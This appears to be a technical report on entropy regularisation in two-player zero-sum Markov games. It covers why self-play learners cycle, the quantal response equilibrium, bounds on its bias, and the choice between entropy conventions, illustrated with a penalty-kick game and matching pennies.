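# Entropy regularisation in two-player zero-sum Markov games

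## Zero-sum Markov games and why self-play in them fails to settle

A zero-sum Markov game models two opponents who act over many steps in an environment that changes in response to both. Whatever one player wins, the other loses. Game theorists usually call it a zero-sum stochastic game. In machine learning, it is the basic model of competitive reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from reward while playing against each other. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, list game playing and robotics among the model's applications.

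Programs for such games often learn by self-play, in which both sides start out weak and improve together, each adjusting to what the other currently does. In many games the two sides then circle the solution and never reach it. Entropy regularisation alters the game slightly by giving each player a small bonus for keeping its choices random. Simple learning rules can then reach a solution, though it differs somewhat from that of the original game.

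### The game and its value

A penalty kick with a possible rebound is small enough to work through by hand. The striker shoots left or right, and the goalkeeper dives left or right at the same time. If the keeper dives the wrong way, the striker scores and play ends. If the keeper guesses correctly, the keeper blocks the shot, but the ball may rebound to the striker, who shoots again. If the keeper guesses correctly on the second shot, the keeper holds the ball. Play ends after the second shot whether or not the striker scores.

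In general, the game has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ (here penalty, rebound and play over), a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ for the maximising player and a set $\mathcal{B}$ for the minimising player. The probability of moving to state $s'$ when the players choose $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ is $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$. The maximising player receives the reward $r(s,a,b)$, which is 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise, and the minimising player loses the same amount. A discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ shrinks later rewards, so a goal one step from now counts as $\gamma$ goals today. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, note that discounting can also be read as a fixed chance that the game stops after each stage. On that reading, $\gamma = 0.8$ means that the loose ball runs back to the striker four times in five.

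A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The maximising player's policy is $\mu(a \mid s)$ and the minimising player's is $\nu(b \mid s)$. Together they fix the value of every state, which is the discounted reward that the maximising player can expect from there on:

$$V^{\mu,\nu}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\nu}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{play starts in } s \,\big],$$

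where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

It helps to split this value by the first pair of actions. The quantity

$$Q^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V^{\mu,\nu}(s')$$

is the value of choosing $a$ against $b$ now and following the policies afterwards. For a fixed state these numbers form a table with one row per action of the maximiser and one column per action of the minimiser, the matrix $Q(s)$.

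On the rebound the table is simple: 0 if the keeper guesses correctly and 1 if not. When both players choose by a fair coin, the rebound is worth ½ to the striker. A parried penalty is therefore worth $0.8 \times ½ = 0.4$, and the table for the penalty itself is

$$Q(\text{penalty}) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With fair coins again, the penalty is worth 0.7. The rebound on its own is a matrix game, which is a zero-sum game with one state where each player moves once. The penalty looks like a matrix game too, but some of its entries depend on how both players will play later.

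Fair coins happen to be the right answer for both players here. That every such game has an answer of this kind is a result of Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, the paper that defined the model; Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. With finitely many states and actions, and with discounting, every state has a minimax value

$$V^\star(s) = \max_{\mu}\min_{\nu} V^{\mu,\nu}(s) = \min_{\nu}\max_{\mu} V^{\mu,\nu}(s).$$

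The order of max and min makes no difference, so a player who plays optimally loses nothing by announcing the policy in advance. Both players also have optimal policies that are stationary, meaning they depend only on the current state. Shapley's version had no discount factor. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Stochastic game*, it instead had a non-zero chance of ending at every step, whatever the players did, which keeps the expected payoff finite.

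The theorem also gives a method for computing the values $V^\star$, which are the only numbers for which each state's value equals the value of the matrix game with entries $r(s,a,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a,b)V^\star(s')$. The penalty example used this method, solving the rebound first and then the penalty. But the method requires knowing the rules of the game, including every transition probability, and solving a matrix game in every state. Learners in self-play can't rely on either, so they adjust their policies a little at a time, based on what happens when they play.

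### Equilibrium, exploitability, entropy and KL divergence

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies $(\mu^\star,\nu^\star)$ from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

$$V^{\mu,\nu^\star}(s) \le V^{\mu^\star,\nu^\star}(s) \le V^{\mu^\star,\nu}(s) \quad \text{for all } \mu, \nu \text{ and } s.$$

The standard small example is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails; the maximiser wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability 1/2, because an opponent can exploit any bias towards one side. The value of the game is 0.

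Exploitability, or the duality gap, measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. It adds up what the two players could gain by switching to their best responses:

$$\text{Gap}(\mu,\nu) = \max_{\mu'} V^{\mu',\nu} - \min_{\nu'} V^{\mu,\nu'}.$$

Suppose the maximiser shows heads 70% of the time and the minimiser 50%. The maximiser can't gain by changing policy, since every policy earns 0 on average against a minimiser who shows heads half the time. The minimiser can win $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ per round on average by always showing tails. The exploitability is therefore 0.4 (or 0.2 in papers that halve it). It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

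Shannon entropy measures how spread out a policy is:

$$\mathcal{H}(\mu) = -\sum_a \mu(a)\log\mu(a).$$

With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the maximum for two actions. The 70/30 policy has entropy 0.611, and a policy that always picks the same action has entropy 0. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \mu') = \sum_a \mu(a)\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu'(a)}.$$

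The KL divergence from the 70/30 policy to the fair coin is 0.082, which equals the shortfall in entropy, $0.693 - 0.611$. The divergence from a policy to the uniform policy equals this shortfall for any number of actions, so penalising it amounts to rewarding entropy. If the arguments are swapped, so that the fair coin comes first, the divergence is 0.087, and it grows without limit as the second policy approaches a deterministic one.

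### Two learners in matching pennies

Multiplicative weights is one of the simplest learning rules for a matrix game. Each player multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that grows with that action's current payoff, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If $A$ is the payoff table and $\eta$ the step size,

$$\mu_{t+1}(a) \propto \mu_t(a)\, e^{\eta [A\nu_t]_a}, \qquad \nu_{t+1}(b) \propto \nu_t(b)\, e^{-\eta [A^\top\mu_t]_b}.$$

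Both players start from the position above, with the maximiser playing heads 70% of the time and the minimiser 50%, and $\eta = 0.1$. Heads and tails give the maximiser the same expected payoff against a fair coin, so its strategy doesn't change. The minimiser faces an opponent who favours heads, so it shifts towards tails and now plays heads 48% of the time. Although both updates are sensible responses, the players' summed KL divergence from equilibrium, with the fair coin as the first argument, rises from 0.087 to 0.088.

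As the minimiser leans further towards tails, the maximiser follows, because it gains by matching. Once the maximiser favours tails, the minimiser turns back towards heads, and the cycle continues. In the limit of very small steps, the path is a closed loop. If each position is written as the maximiser's and minimiser's probabilities of heads, in that order, the loop runs from (0.7, 0.5) through (0.5, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7) back to the start. Exploitability along the loop varies between 0.40 and about 0.58, so it never approaches zero.

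Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this also happens in many other zero-sum games when players follow the regularised leader, meaning that each player picks the policy that maximises its total payoff so far minus a penalty term. An entropy-based penalty gives multiplicative weights, and a quadratic one gives a form of gradient ascent. In any two-player zero-sum matrix game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path in continuous time returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. If no equilibrium uses every action, play first narrows to the actions that equilibria do use and then cycles among those. These rules converge only when the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is deterministic, so they do not converge in games that reward bluffing or unpredictability.

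Real learners take finite steps, which makes the problem worse. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that the KL divergence from an equilibrium that uses every action does not shrink, and that play drifts towards the boundary, where some actions have probability near zero. They argue that the same holds for gradient descent, for players with different step sizes and even for step sizes that decrease over time, so lowering the learning rate does not solve the problem by itself.

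Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, ran plain gradient steps on matching pennies for 5,000 iterations with a step size of 0.15, and the policies spiralled out from the centre. They proved that in two-action games of this type, from any start other than the equilibrium, at least one player eventually plays deterministically at every step. Each turn of the spiral takes longer than the one before, while the number of steps in which the policies change stays about the same per turn. The training curve therefore has long flat stretches followed by sudden swings, and an observer could easily mistake a flat stretch for convergence.

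These results assume that each player sees the exact expected payoff of every action. Play still does not settle when players sample their opponent's moves instead. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that realised play concentrates around deterministic choices, whereas equilibrium in matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors requires players to randomise evenly.

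Follow the regularised leader uses an entropy penalty in its update rule but leaves the game and its payoffs unchanged. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) show in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that such update rules cannot converge in a game whose equilibrium is mixed over all actions, as long as the reward depends only on the actions. The entropy regularisation discussed in this report instead adds an entropy term to the reward itself, so that a player's payoff depends on how random its policy is.

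### The last iterate and the average

In matrix games, cycling matters less because the time-averaged policies still come close to equilibrium. The standard argument uses regret, which is how much more the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight than the player did. In a zero-sum matrix game, the exploitability of the two time-averaged policies equals the sum of the players' average regrets, so if both regrets per round go to zero, the averages approach equilibrium. In the matching pennies loop, for example, playing heads with probability 70% at one point and 30% at another averages out to the equilibrium probability of 50%. With a fixed step size $\eta$, the general guarantee is only that the averages get within an error proportional to $\eta$, but Bailey and Piliouras proved that for gradient descent in two-action games they converge to the exact equilibrium.

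Training therefore yields two candidate policies, the last iterate and the average. The last iterate is the learner's policy when training stops, and the average is the mean of all its policies during training. When the policy is a small table of probabilities, keeping a running average takes almost no computation or memory.

Averaging is harder with neural networks. A network's policy is a non-linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two networks does not generally give a network whose action probabilities are the average of theirs. Perolat and colleagues call such function approximators "inherently difficult to time-average", and Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, say that one reason researchers turned to the last iterate is that averaging large models is infeasible. One workaround is to store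 many snapshots and draw one at random before each game, but the storage needed grows with the number of snapshots. Another is Neural Fictitious Self-Play, a 2016 method that accumulates data on past play and trains on it. Perolat and colleagues report that it kept two data sets of 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game, which is manageable for a toy version of poker but impractical for a large game.

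The average is also a poor guide to how the learner behaves during training. Both players learn from data generated by their current policies, and near the boundary these policies hardly ever choose some actions. The players can therefore stop exploring even while the average looks good.

### What more states add

In a matrix game, the payoff $\mu^\top A\nu$ is linear in each player's own policy. With several states, the value is generally not linear, because it multiplies a player's action probabilities in one state by the same player's probabilities in the next. Zeng and colleagues note that the value is in general neither concave in the maximiser's policy nor convex in the minimiser's, so the usual theory of minimax optimisation does not apply.

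The penalty shows how this undermines averaging. Against a keeper who always dives left, a striker who shoots left at the penalty and right on the rebound has value 0.8, because the first shot is parried and the second goes in whenever the ball comes back. A striker who shoots right at the penalty and left on the rebound scores at once and has value 1. Averaging the two policies state by state gives a striker who shoots left or right with equal probability in both states. The first shot goes in half the time, and the rebound adds $½ \times 0.8 \times ½ = 0.2$, for a total of 0.7, which is worse than either original policy. Tossing a coin before the kick and then sticking to one of the two policies would give 0.9. The state-by-state average does worse because it gives equal weight to the second striker's rebound plan, which that striker never had to use. More generally, Daskalakis, Foster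 and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that averaging may fail altogether outside the convex-concave setting, since its analysis depends on that structure.

The other difficulty is that neither learner faces a fixed problem. If the keeper's policy never changed, the striker would be solving an ordinary single-agent task, with the keeper as part of the environment. But the keeper is learning too. Suppose the striker always shoots the rebound to the left. Against a keeper who dives at random on rebounds, a parried penalty is worth 0.4 to the striker. Once the keeper has learnt to dive left on rebounds, a parried penalty is worth nothing. What the striker had learnt about the first shot is then out of date, although the rules have not changed.

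Self-play can cycle even when the players know the exact value of every action against the current opponent. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Anne Condon on games in which only one player acts in each state. In these games, play can cycle if both players improve their policies independently or if both jump to a best response each time. It converges if one player improves gradually while the other best-responds.

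That asymmetry also leads to the main positive result without regularisation. Against a fixed opponent, a policy that no small change can improve is essentially the best one overall, so a lone learner does not get stuck at a poor local optimum. Daskalakis and colleagues used this property to prove that two independent policy-gradient learners approach equilibrium if one learns much more slowly than the other. The theorem is important but impractical as a training method. For a target error of $\epsilon$, the proof sets the two step sizes on the order of $\epsilon^{6}$ and $\epsilon^{10.5}$, and it guarantees only the slow player's performance averaged over all of training, not the last iterate. Zeng and colleagues infer from those step sizes that the error shrinks no faster than $k^{-1/10.5}$ after $k$ updates. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,400 times as many updates.

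Researchers used the entropy term before they applied it to prevent cycling. Ronald Williams and Jing Peng added one to a single-agent policy-gradient method in 1991 to keep the learner from committing too early to one action, and later maximum-entropy methods made it part of the objective. Cen and colleagues recount that in economics, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium in 1995 for players with imperfect knowledge of their payoffs, and that it is also the equilibrium of the game with the entropy term added.

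## Writing the entropy-regularised objective and finding the equilibrium it defines

Entropy regularisation keeps the states, actions and transitions of the original game and changes only the reward. At each step the maximising player receives

$$r(s,a,b) - \tau\log\mu(a \mid s) + \tau\log\nu(b \mid s),$$

and the minimising player loses the same amount. The temperature $\tau \ge 0$ is the weight on the two new terms, and $\tau = 0$ gives back the original game. Discounting and adding up these rewards gives what Cen and colleagues call the soft value of a state:

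$$V_\tau^{\mu,\nu}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\nu}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(r_t - \tau\log\mu(a_t \mid s_t) + \tau\log\nu(b_t \mid s_t)\big)\;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big].$$

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so $-\tau\log\mu(a \mid s)$ adds a non-negative bonus to the maximiser's reward, and the bonus is larger for less probable actions. At $\tau = 1$, the bonus is 2.30 for an action with probability 0.1 and 0.105 for an action with probability 0.9. The average bonus under the policy in a given state is $\tau$ times the policy's Shannon entropy in that state. With two actions, this average is at most $0.693\,\tau$ per step, which a player reaches by choosing each action with probability 1/2.

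The minimiser's entropy term has the opposite sign, so each player receives a bonus for its own randomness and a penalty for its opponent's. The players' total payoffs still sum to zero. *Relu and softplus neural nets as zero-sum turn-based games* (2025) uses the same terms for games in which only one player acts in each state, and that player receives the bonus.

### The equilibrium in a matrix game

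It is easiest to start with one player. Hold the minimiser's policy $\nu$ fixed and let $x_a = [A\nu]_a$ be the expected payoff of action $a$. The maximiser then wants the policy with the largest $\sum_a \mu(a)x_a + \tau\mathcal{H}(\mu)$. Define

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{x_a/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} e^{x_{a'}/\tau}.$$

Then $x_a = \tau\log p(a) + \tau\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

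$$\sum_a \mu(a)x_a + \tau\mathcal{H}(\mu) = \tau\log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, p).$$

The KL divergence is zero when $\mu = p$ and positive otherwise, so $p$ is the only best response, and it is worth $\tau\log Z$. In a turn-based game this solves a whole state, once the values of the later states are known. When both players move at once, each best response depends on the other player's policy, and an equilibrium has to satisfy both conditions:

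$$\mu_\tau(a) \propto e^{[A\nu_\tau]_a/\tau}, \qquad \nu_\tau(b) \propto e^{-[A^\top\mu_\tau]_b/\tau}.$$

These are the logit equations, and their solution is the quantal response equilibrium (QRE). The temperature $\tau$ has the same units as the reward, and a payoff advantage of $\tau$ multiplies the odds of an action by $e \approx 2.72$. Multiplying all rewards by ten therefore changes the equilibrium unless $\tau$ is also multiplied by ten.

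An equilibrium exists by the minimax theorem, because the objective is concave in $\mu$ and convex in $\nu$. It is also unique, because of the entropy term. In the original game, the payoff is linear in each player's own policy, so a player who is indifferent between two actions is indifferent between all mixtures of them. This happens in matching pennies when the opponent plays heads and tails with equal probability. The entropy term makes the objective strongly concave in $\mu$ and strongly convex in $\nu$, meaning that it curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so each player has a single best response to each opposing policy. If there were two equilibria, $(\mu_1,\nu_1)$ and $(\mu_2,\nu_2)$, then $(\mu_1,\nu_2)$ would also be an equilibrium, because equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable. Both $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ would then be best responses to $\nu_2$, so they must be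 the same policy. The same argument shows that $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the same.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria…*, use a related property called strong monotonicity to prove both that the equilibrium is unique and that their learning rule converges.

Every action has positive probability at the QRE, since an exponential is never zero. This is because the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so moving a little probability onto an unused action always improves the player's regularised objective, however bad the action is. But the probability can still be tiny. At $\tau = 0.1$, an action whose expected payoff is 1 worse than the best action's gets $e^{-10}$ times its probability, so it is chosen about once for every 22,000 times the best action is chosen.

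Uniqueness is useful for planning as well as for learning. In *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) study what happens when players announce their policies as they play, which turns a game with hidden information into one that a program can solve backwards from the end. One of their examples is rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes whenever someone plays scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the first player announces this policy, every reply earns the second player the same amount, so always playing rock is as good as any other reply. But always playing rock is badly exploitable in the original game, where nobody announces a policy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues prove that this problem disappears for any regularised objective with a unique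 equilibrium in every subgame.

In a Markov game the logit equations hold in each state, with the payoff table replaced by the table of soft action values

$$Q_\tau(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_\tau(s')\big].$$

Like the original value, the soft value is generally neither concave nor convex in a player's whole policy, so the uniqueness argument applies one state at a time, given the soft minimax values of the states that follow. Cen and colleagues define the matrix game with the correct entropy signs, but they reverse both signs in the formula for the per-state game in the Markov part of their paper.

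### The same equilibrium from noisy payoffs

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, derived this equilibrium without rewarding players for randomness. Their players choose actions based on expected payoff but make errors, and they assume that their opponents do the same. In the logit version, a player adds an independent random error to the expected payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution with scale $\tau$, the choice probabilities are exactly those above.

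A short calculation shows why. If the $E_a$ are independent exponential random variables with rate 1, then each $-\log E_a$ has a Gumbel distribution. The total $x_a - \tau\log E_a$ is highest for the action with the smallest $E_a e^{-x_a/\tau}$. That quantity is exponential with rate $e^{x_a/\tau}$, and the probability that a given action has the smallest value is proportional to its rate.

On this reading, $\tau$ measures the size of the players' mistakes. A Gumbel error with scale $\tau$ has a standard deviation of about $1.28\,\tau$, so when $\tau = 1$ the players misjudge each payoff by about 1.28 units.

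McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from laboratory games. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) later showed that, without further restrictions on the errors, the model can account for any behaviour in any such game. This makes it hard to test as a theory of human behaviour. The criticism matters less for training agents, because the designer chooses both the logit form and the temperature.

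McKelvey and Palfrey also showed that as the errors vanish, the logit QRE approaches Nash equilibria, and in almost all games it picks out a single one. For zero-sum matrix games it is possible to say which. Let $v$ be the value of the original game and $(\mu',\nu')$ any of its Nash equilibria. The maximiser can't gain by switching from $\mu_\tau$ to $\mu'$, which guarantees at least $v$, so

$$\mu_\tau^\top A\nu_\tau + \tau\mathcal{H}(\mu_\tau) \ge v + \tau\mathcal{H}(\mu').$$

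The minimiser's condition is $\mu_\tau^\top A\nu_\tau - \tau\mathcal{H}(\nu_\tau) \le v - \tau\mathcal{H}(\nu')$. Subtracting this from the maximiser's condition and dividing by $\tau$ gives $\mathcal{H}(\mu_\tau) + \mathcal{H}(\nu_\tau) \ge \mathcal{H}(\mu') + \mathcal{H}(\nu')$. The QRE therefore has at least as much total entropy as every Nash equilibrium, and it approaches the Nash equilibrium with the most total entropy as $\tau$ falls to zero.

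### A two-by-two game worked through

Matching pennies is a poor test of how much the entropy term distorts a game. Against a fair coin both actions pay the same, the logit equations return a fair coin, and the QRE equals the Nash equilibrium at every temperature. The same goes for the penalty kick and its rebound, where the two players' entropy payments also cancel. A lopsided game is more informative:

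$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the maximiser and the minimiser play their first action. The maximiser's first row pays $3q - 1$ and its second row $1 - 2q$, which are equal at $q = 0.4$. The table is symmetric, so the minimiser is indifferent at $p = 0.4$. The Nash equilibrium is therefore 0.4 for both players, and the value of the game is 0.2. The logit equations become

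$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(5q-2)/\tau}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{(5p-2)/\tau}}.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first leaves one equation in $p$. Its right-hand side falls as $p$ rises, so it has exactly one solution, which bisection finds. The table below shows the exploitability of the QRE policies in the original game, and its last column shows the general bound derived in the next part.

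| $\tau$ | $p$ | $q$ | Exploitability | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.032 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.380 | 0.139 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.195 | 1.386 |
| 10 | 0.511 | 0.486 | 0.480 | 13.863 |

The entropy terms favour moving both players towards 0.5. The maximiser moves that way, but at moderate temperatures the minimiser moves slightly away from 0.5. When the maximiser plays its first row more often, the first column becomes worse for the minimiser, and this outweighs the entropy term. At $\tau \approx 1.23$ the minimiser is back at exactly 0.4 while the maximiser plays 0.5, so one player's policy can match the unregularised equilibrium by coincidence.

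At $\tau = 1$, almost all of the exploitability comes from the maximiser's policy. When the two QRE policies play each other, the average payoff is 0.196. A minimiser who instead always plays the second column lowers it to 0.023, a gain of 0.173, while the maximiser could gain only 0.022 by deviating. Average self-play scores would not reveal this exploitability, because 0.196 is very close to the true value of 0.2.

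The equations also don't provide a learning rule by themselves. The obvious procedure is to guess $p$, compute $q$, compute a new $p$ and repeat. At $\tau = 1$, starting from $p = 0.5$, this gives 0.472, 0.514, 0.452 and 0.544, each further from the equilibrium than the last.

### How far the equilibrium can be from Nash

For any discounted zero-sum Markov game, the exploitability of the QRE in the original game satisfies

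$$\text{Gap}(\mu_\tau,\nu_\tau) \le \frac{\tau\,(\log|\mathcal{A}| + \log|\mathcal{B}|)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof uses only the fact that entropy lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of actions. For any pair of policies, the original value equals the soft value, minus $\tau$ times the maximiser's discounted entropy along the play, plus $\tau$ times the minimiser's. Each player's discounted entropy lies between zero and $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the logarithm of its number of actions.

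Suppose the maximiser deviates from the QRE to some policy $\mu'$. Dropping its own entropy, which enters with a minus sign, and bounding the minimiser's gives

$$V^{\mu',\nu_\tau}(s) \le V_\tau^{\mu',\nu_\tau}(s) + \frac{\tau\log|\mathcal{B}|}{1-\gamma} \le V_\tau^\star(s) + \frac{\tau\log|\mathcal{B}|}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V_\tau^\star$ is the soft minimax value. The second step holds because no deviation raises the soft value at the QRE. In the same way, whatever policy $\nu'$ the minimiser deviates to,

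$$V^{\mu_\tau,\nu'}(s) \ge V_\tau^\star(s) - \frac{\tau\log|\mathcal{A}|}{1-\gamma}.$$

Subtracting the second bound from the first gives the result. Cen and colleagues bound the difference between the soft value and the original value of any policy pair by the same expression. Applying this bound once to each player's deviation would give twice the gap derived here, because the bound ignores the signs of the entropy terms.

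Because of the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, longer games need a smaller $\tau$ for the same guarantee. With ten actions per player and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about $460\,\tau$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can be as large as 100, and guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 1 requires $\tau$ below about 0.0022. Sokota and colleagues (2023) give a similar bound for games with a fixed number of steps $T$, with $T$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

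In the worked game, which has one state and no future, the bound is $2\tau\log 2 \approx 1.386\,\tau$. This is about seven times the true exploitability at $\tau = 1$ and about four times at $\tau = 0.1$. At $\tau = 10$ the bound is 13.9, but exploitability in this game cannot exceed 3.

For matrix games there is an exact formula. At the QRE, $x_a = \tau\log\mu_\tau(a) + \tau\log Z$, so the most the maximiser can gain by deviating is

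$$\max_a x_a - \sum_a\mu_\tau(a)x_a = \tau\big(\mathcal{H}(\mu_\tau) + \log\max_a\mu_\tau(a)\big).$$

The exploitability is the sum of this and the same expression for the minimiser. For a uniform policy the entropy is $\log n$ and the largest probability is $1/n$, so the two terms cancel, which is why matching pennies shows no bias. A nearly deterministic policy also loses little. The loss is largest between these extremes, where it reaches $0.278\,\tau$ per player with two actions, so the exploitability of a QRE in a two-by-two game is at most about $0.56\,\tau$. With 100 actions the largest loss is $2.63\,\tau$ per player, compared with $4.61\,\tau$ in the general bound, so the bound gets relatively tighter as the number of actions grows.

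### Whose future entropy counts

In a matrix game, a player can't influence the opponent's entropy. With several states, a player's actions affect which states come next, and so how much entropy both players collect there. Researchers have used three conventions for handling this, and they lead to different equilibria.

The objective above is the first, which Sokota and colleagues call MiniMaxEnt. It adds the player's own entropy to future values and subtracts the opponent's. The second, MaxEnt, adds only the player's own entropy. This is the natural extension of single-agent maximum-entropy learning, but the game is no longer zero-sum, because both players can benefit from reaching a state where both can randomise.

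In the penalty kick, the rebound lets each player collect another $\tau\log 2$ of entropy. Under MaxEnt with $\gamma = 0.8$, a parried shot is worth $0.8\,(0.5 + 0.693\,\tau)$ to the striker, and a goal is worth 1. Above $\tau \approx 1.08$, the striker would rather have the shot saved than score. Under MiniMaxEnt, the two entropy terms on the rebound cancel, so a parried shot is worth 0.4 at any temperature. MiniMaxEnt still distorts games in which the players have different numbers of actions. If the striker could aim at four corners of the goal and the keeper could only dive to two sides, the regularised game would overrate the rebound for the striker by up to $\tau\log 4$, depending on how predictable the keeper was.

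The third convention rewards entropy in the current state but leaves it out of future values. Programmers use it when they add an entropy bonus to the policy's loss function but train the value estimates on the original reward. Its equilibrium is the agent quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey defined in 1998 for games with several moves. They treat each decision point as if a separate agent chose there, with its own errors.

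MiniMaxEnt has the strongest theory. Sokota and colleagues credit Perolat and colleagues with proving that its equilibrium is unique at any positive temperature in games with a fixed number of steps, even when players have hidden information. MiniMaxEnt also avoids a problem with the third convention, under which improving an action can lower a state's value. Suppose a player has one action worth 1 and another worth −5, at $\tau = 1$. The player's logit policy earns 0.985 on average. If the second action improves to −0.5, the player chooses it more often and the average falls to 0.726. The soft value $\tau\log Z$ instead rises from 1.002 to 1.201. Having values that rise when an action improves helps methods that compute them by working backwards.

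The choice between MaxEnt and MiniMaxEnt may matter less in practice than in theory. Sokota and colleagues tried both on four small card, dice and board games, lowering the temperature during training, and their learning rule showed convergent behaviour with each. These experiments tested whether the rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in the limit. At a fixed temperature, the choice still determines which equilibrium the learner approaches.

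### Randomising over plans or over single moves

Any sequential game can also be written as one large matrix game, in which each action is a complete plan for what to do in every situation. The QRE of that matrix game is the normal-form QRE. Sokota and colleagues note that it generally differs from the agent QRE.

A small example shows the difference. A player can stop, or continue and pick one of two final moves, and every outcome pays zero. The three distinct plans are equally good, so in the normal-form QRE the player stops with probability 1/3. In the agent QRE, both actions at the first decision have value zero, so the player stops with probability 1/2. If an action's value also includes future entropy, continuing is worth an extra $\tau\log 2$, which doubles its odds and returns the stopping probability to 1/3.

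That last agreement depends on the example. Suppose a coin toss comes between the two decisions and the player sees the result. A plan for continuing must now specify a final move for heads and another for tails, so there are five plans in all. The normal-form QRE stops with probability 1/5, while the version with future entropy still stops with probability 1/3. Results like these conflict with game theory's invariance principle, under which equivalent descriptions of a game should lead to the same prediction. McKelvey and Palfrey pointed out that agent QRE systematically departs from this principle.

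When both players in a Markov game see the state, randomising state by state is the obvious choice because policies already have that form. The choice matters more in games such as poker. Sokota and colleagues proved fast convergence for the normal-form version but had only experimental evidence for the agent version, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works.

### Other reference policies

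Entropy favours the uniform policy. Replacing it with a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy $\rho$ favours $\rho$ instead, and the maximiser's logit equation becomes

$$\mu_\tau(a) \propto \rho(a)\,e^{[A\nu_\tau]_a/\tau}.$$

The equilibrium stays unique as long as $\rho$ gives every action positive probability. An action with $\rho(a) = 0$ would never appear in the policy. With a uniform reference, the two formulations agree if every state offers the same number of actions. If the number varies, as it does in most board games, the entropy version, unlike the KL version, also gives a player a bonus for reaching positions where it has more legal moves.

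A good reference reduces the bias. If the two players' references formed a Nash equilibrium, the regularised equilibrium would be that same equilibrium at every temperature, because every action a player's reference uses has the same expected payoff against the other player's reference. Nobody has such references at the start of training, but some methods improve their references as they run.

A poor reference $\rho$ can produce a larger bias than the uniform policy. Sokota and colleagues (2023) bound the exploitability by $\tau T\,|\log\epsilon|$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest probability that $\rho$ gives to any action. A reference that almost rules out an important move therefore needs a much lower temperature $\tau$ for the same guarantee.

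### Different temperatures for the two players

The two players can also have separate temperatures, $\tau_\mu$ and $\tau_\nu$. The game remains zero-sum and its equilibrium unique as long as both are positive. Cen and colleagues note that their convergence results still hold in this case, where the lower temperature governs the speed of convergence and the higher one limits the step size.

*Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) sets one player's penalty to zero and penalises the other using the squared length of the policy vector instead of entropy. If the penalty is weak enough, the penalised player's equilibrium policy is exactly optimal in the original game. When both players are penalised, this almost never happens unless the original equilibrium is uniform. In a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors, the one-sided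 penalty gave an exact answer for strengths up to 2.5, while the two-sided penalty gave a wrong answer at every strength.

The same thing happens with entropy in the worked game. If only the maximiser has an entropy bonus, it maximises

$$\min(3p-1,\; 1-2p) + \tau_\mu\mathcal{H}(p).$$

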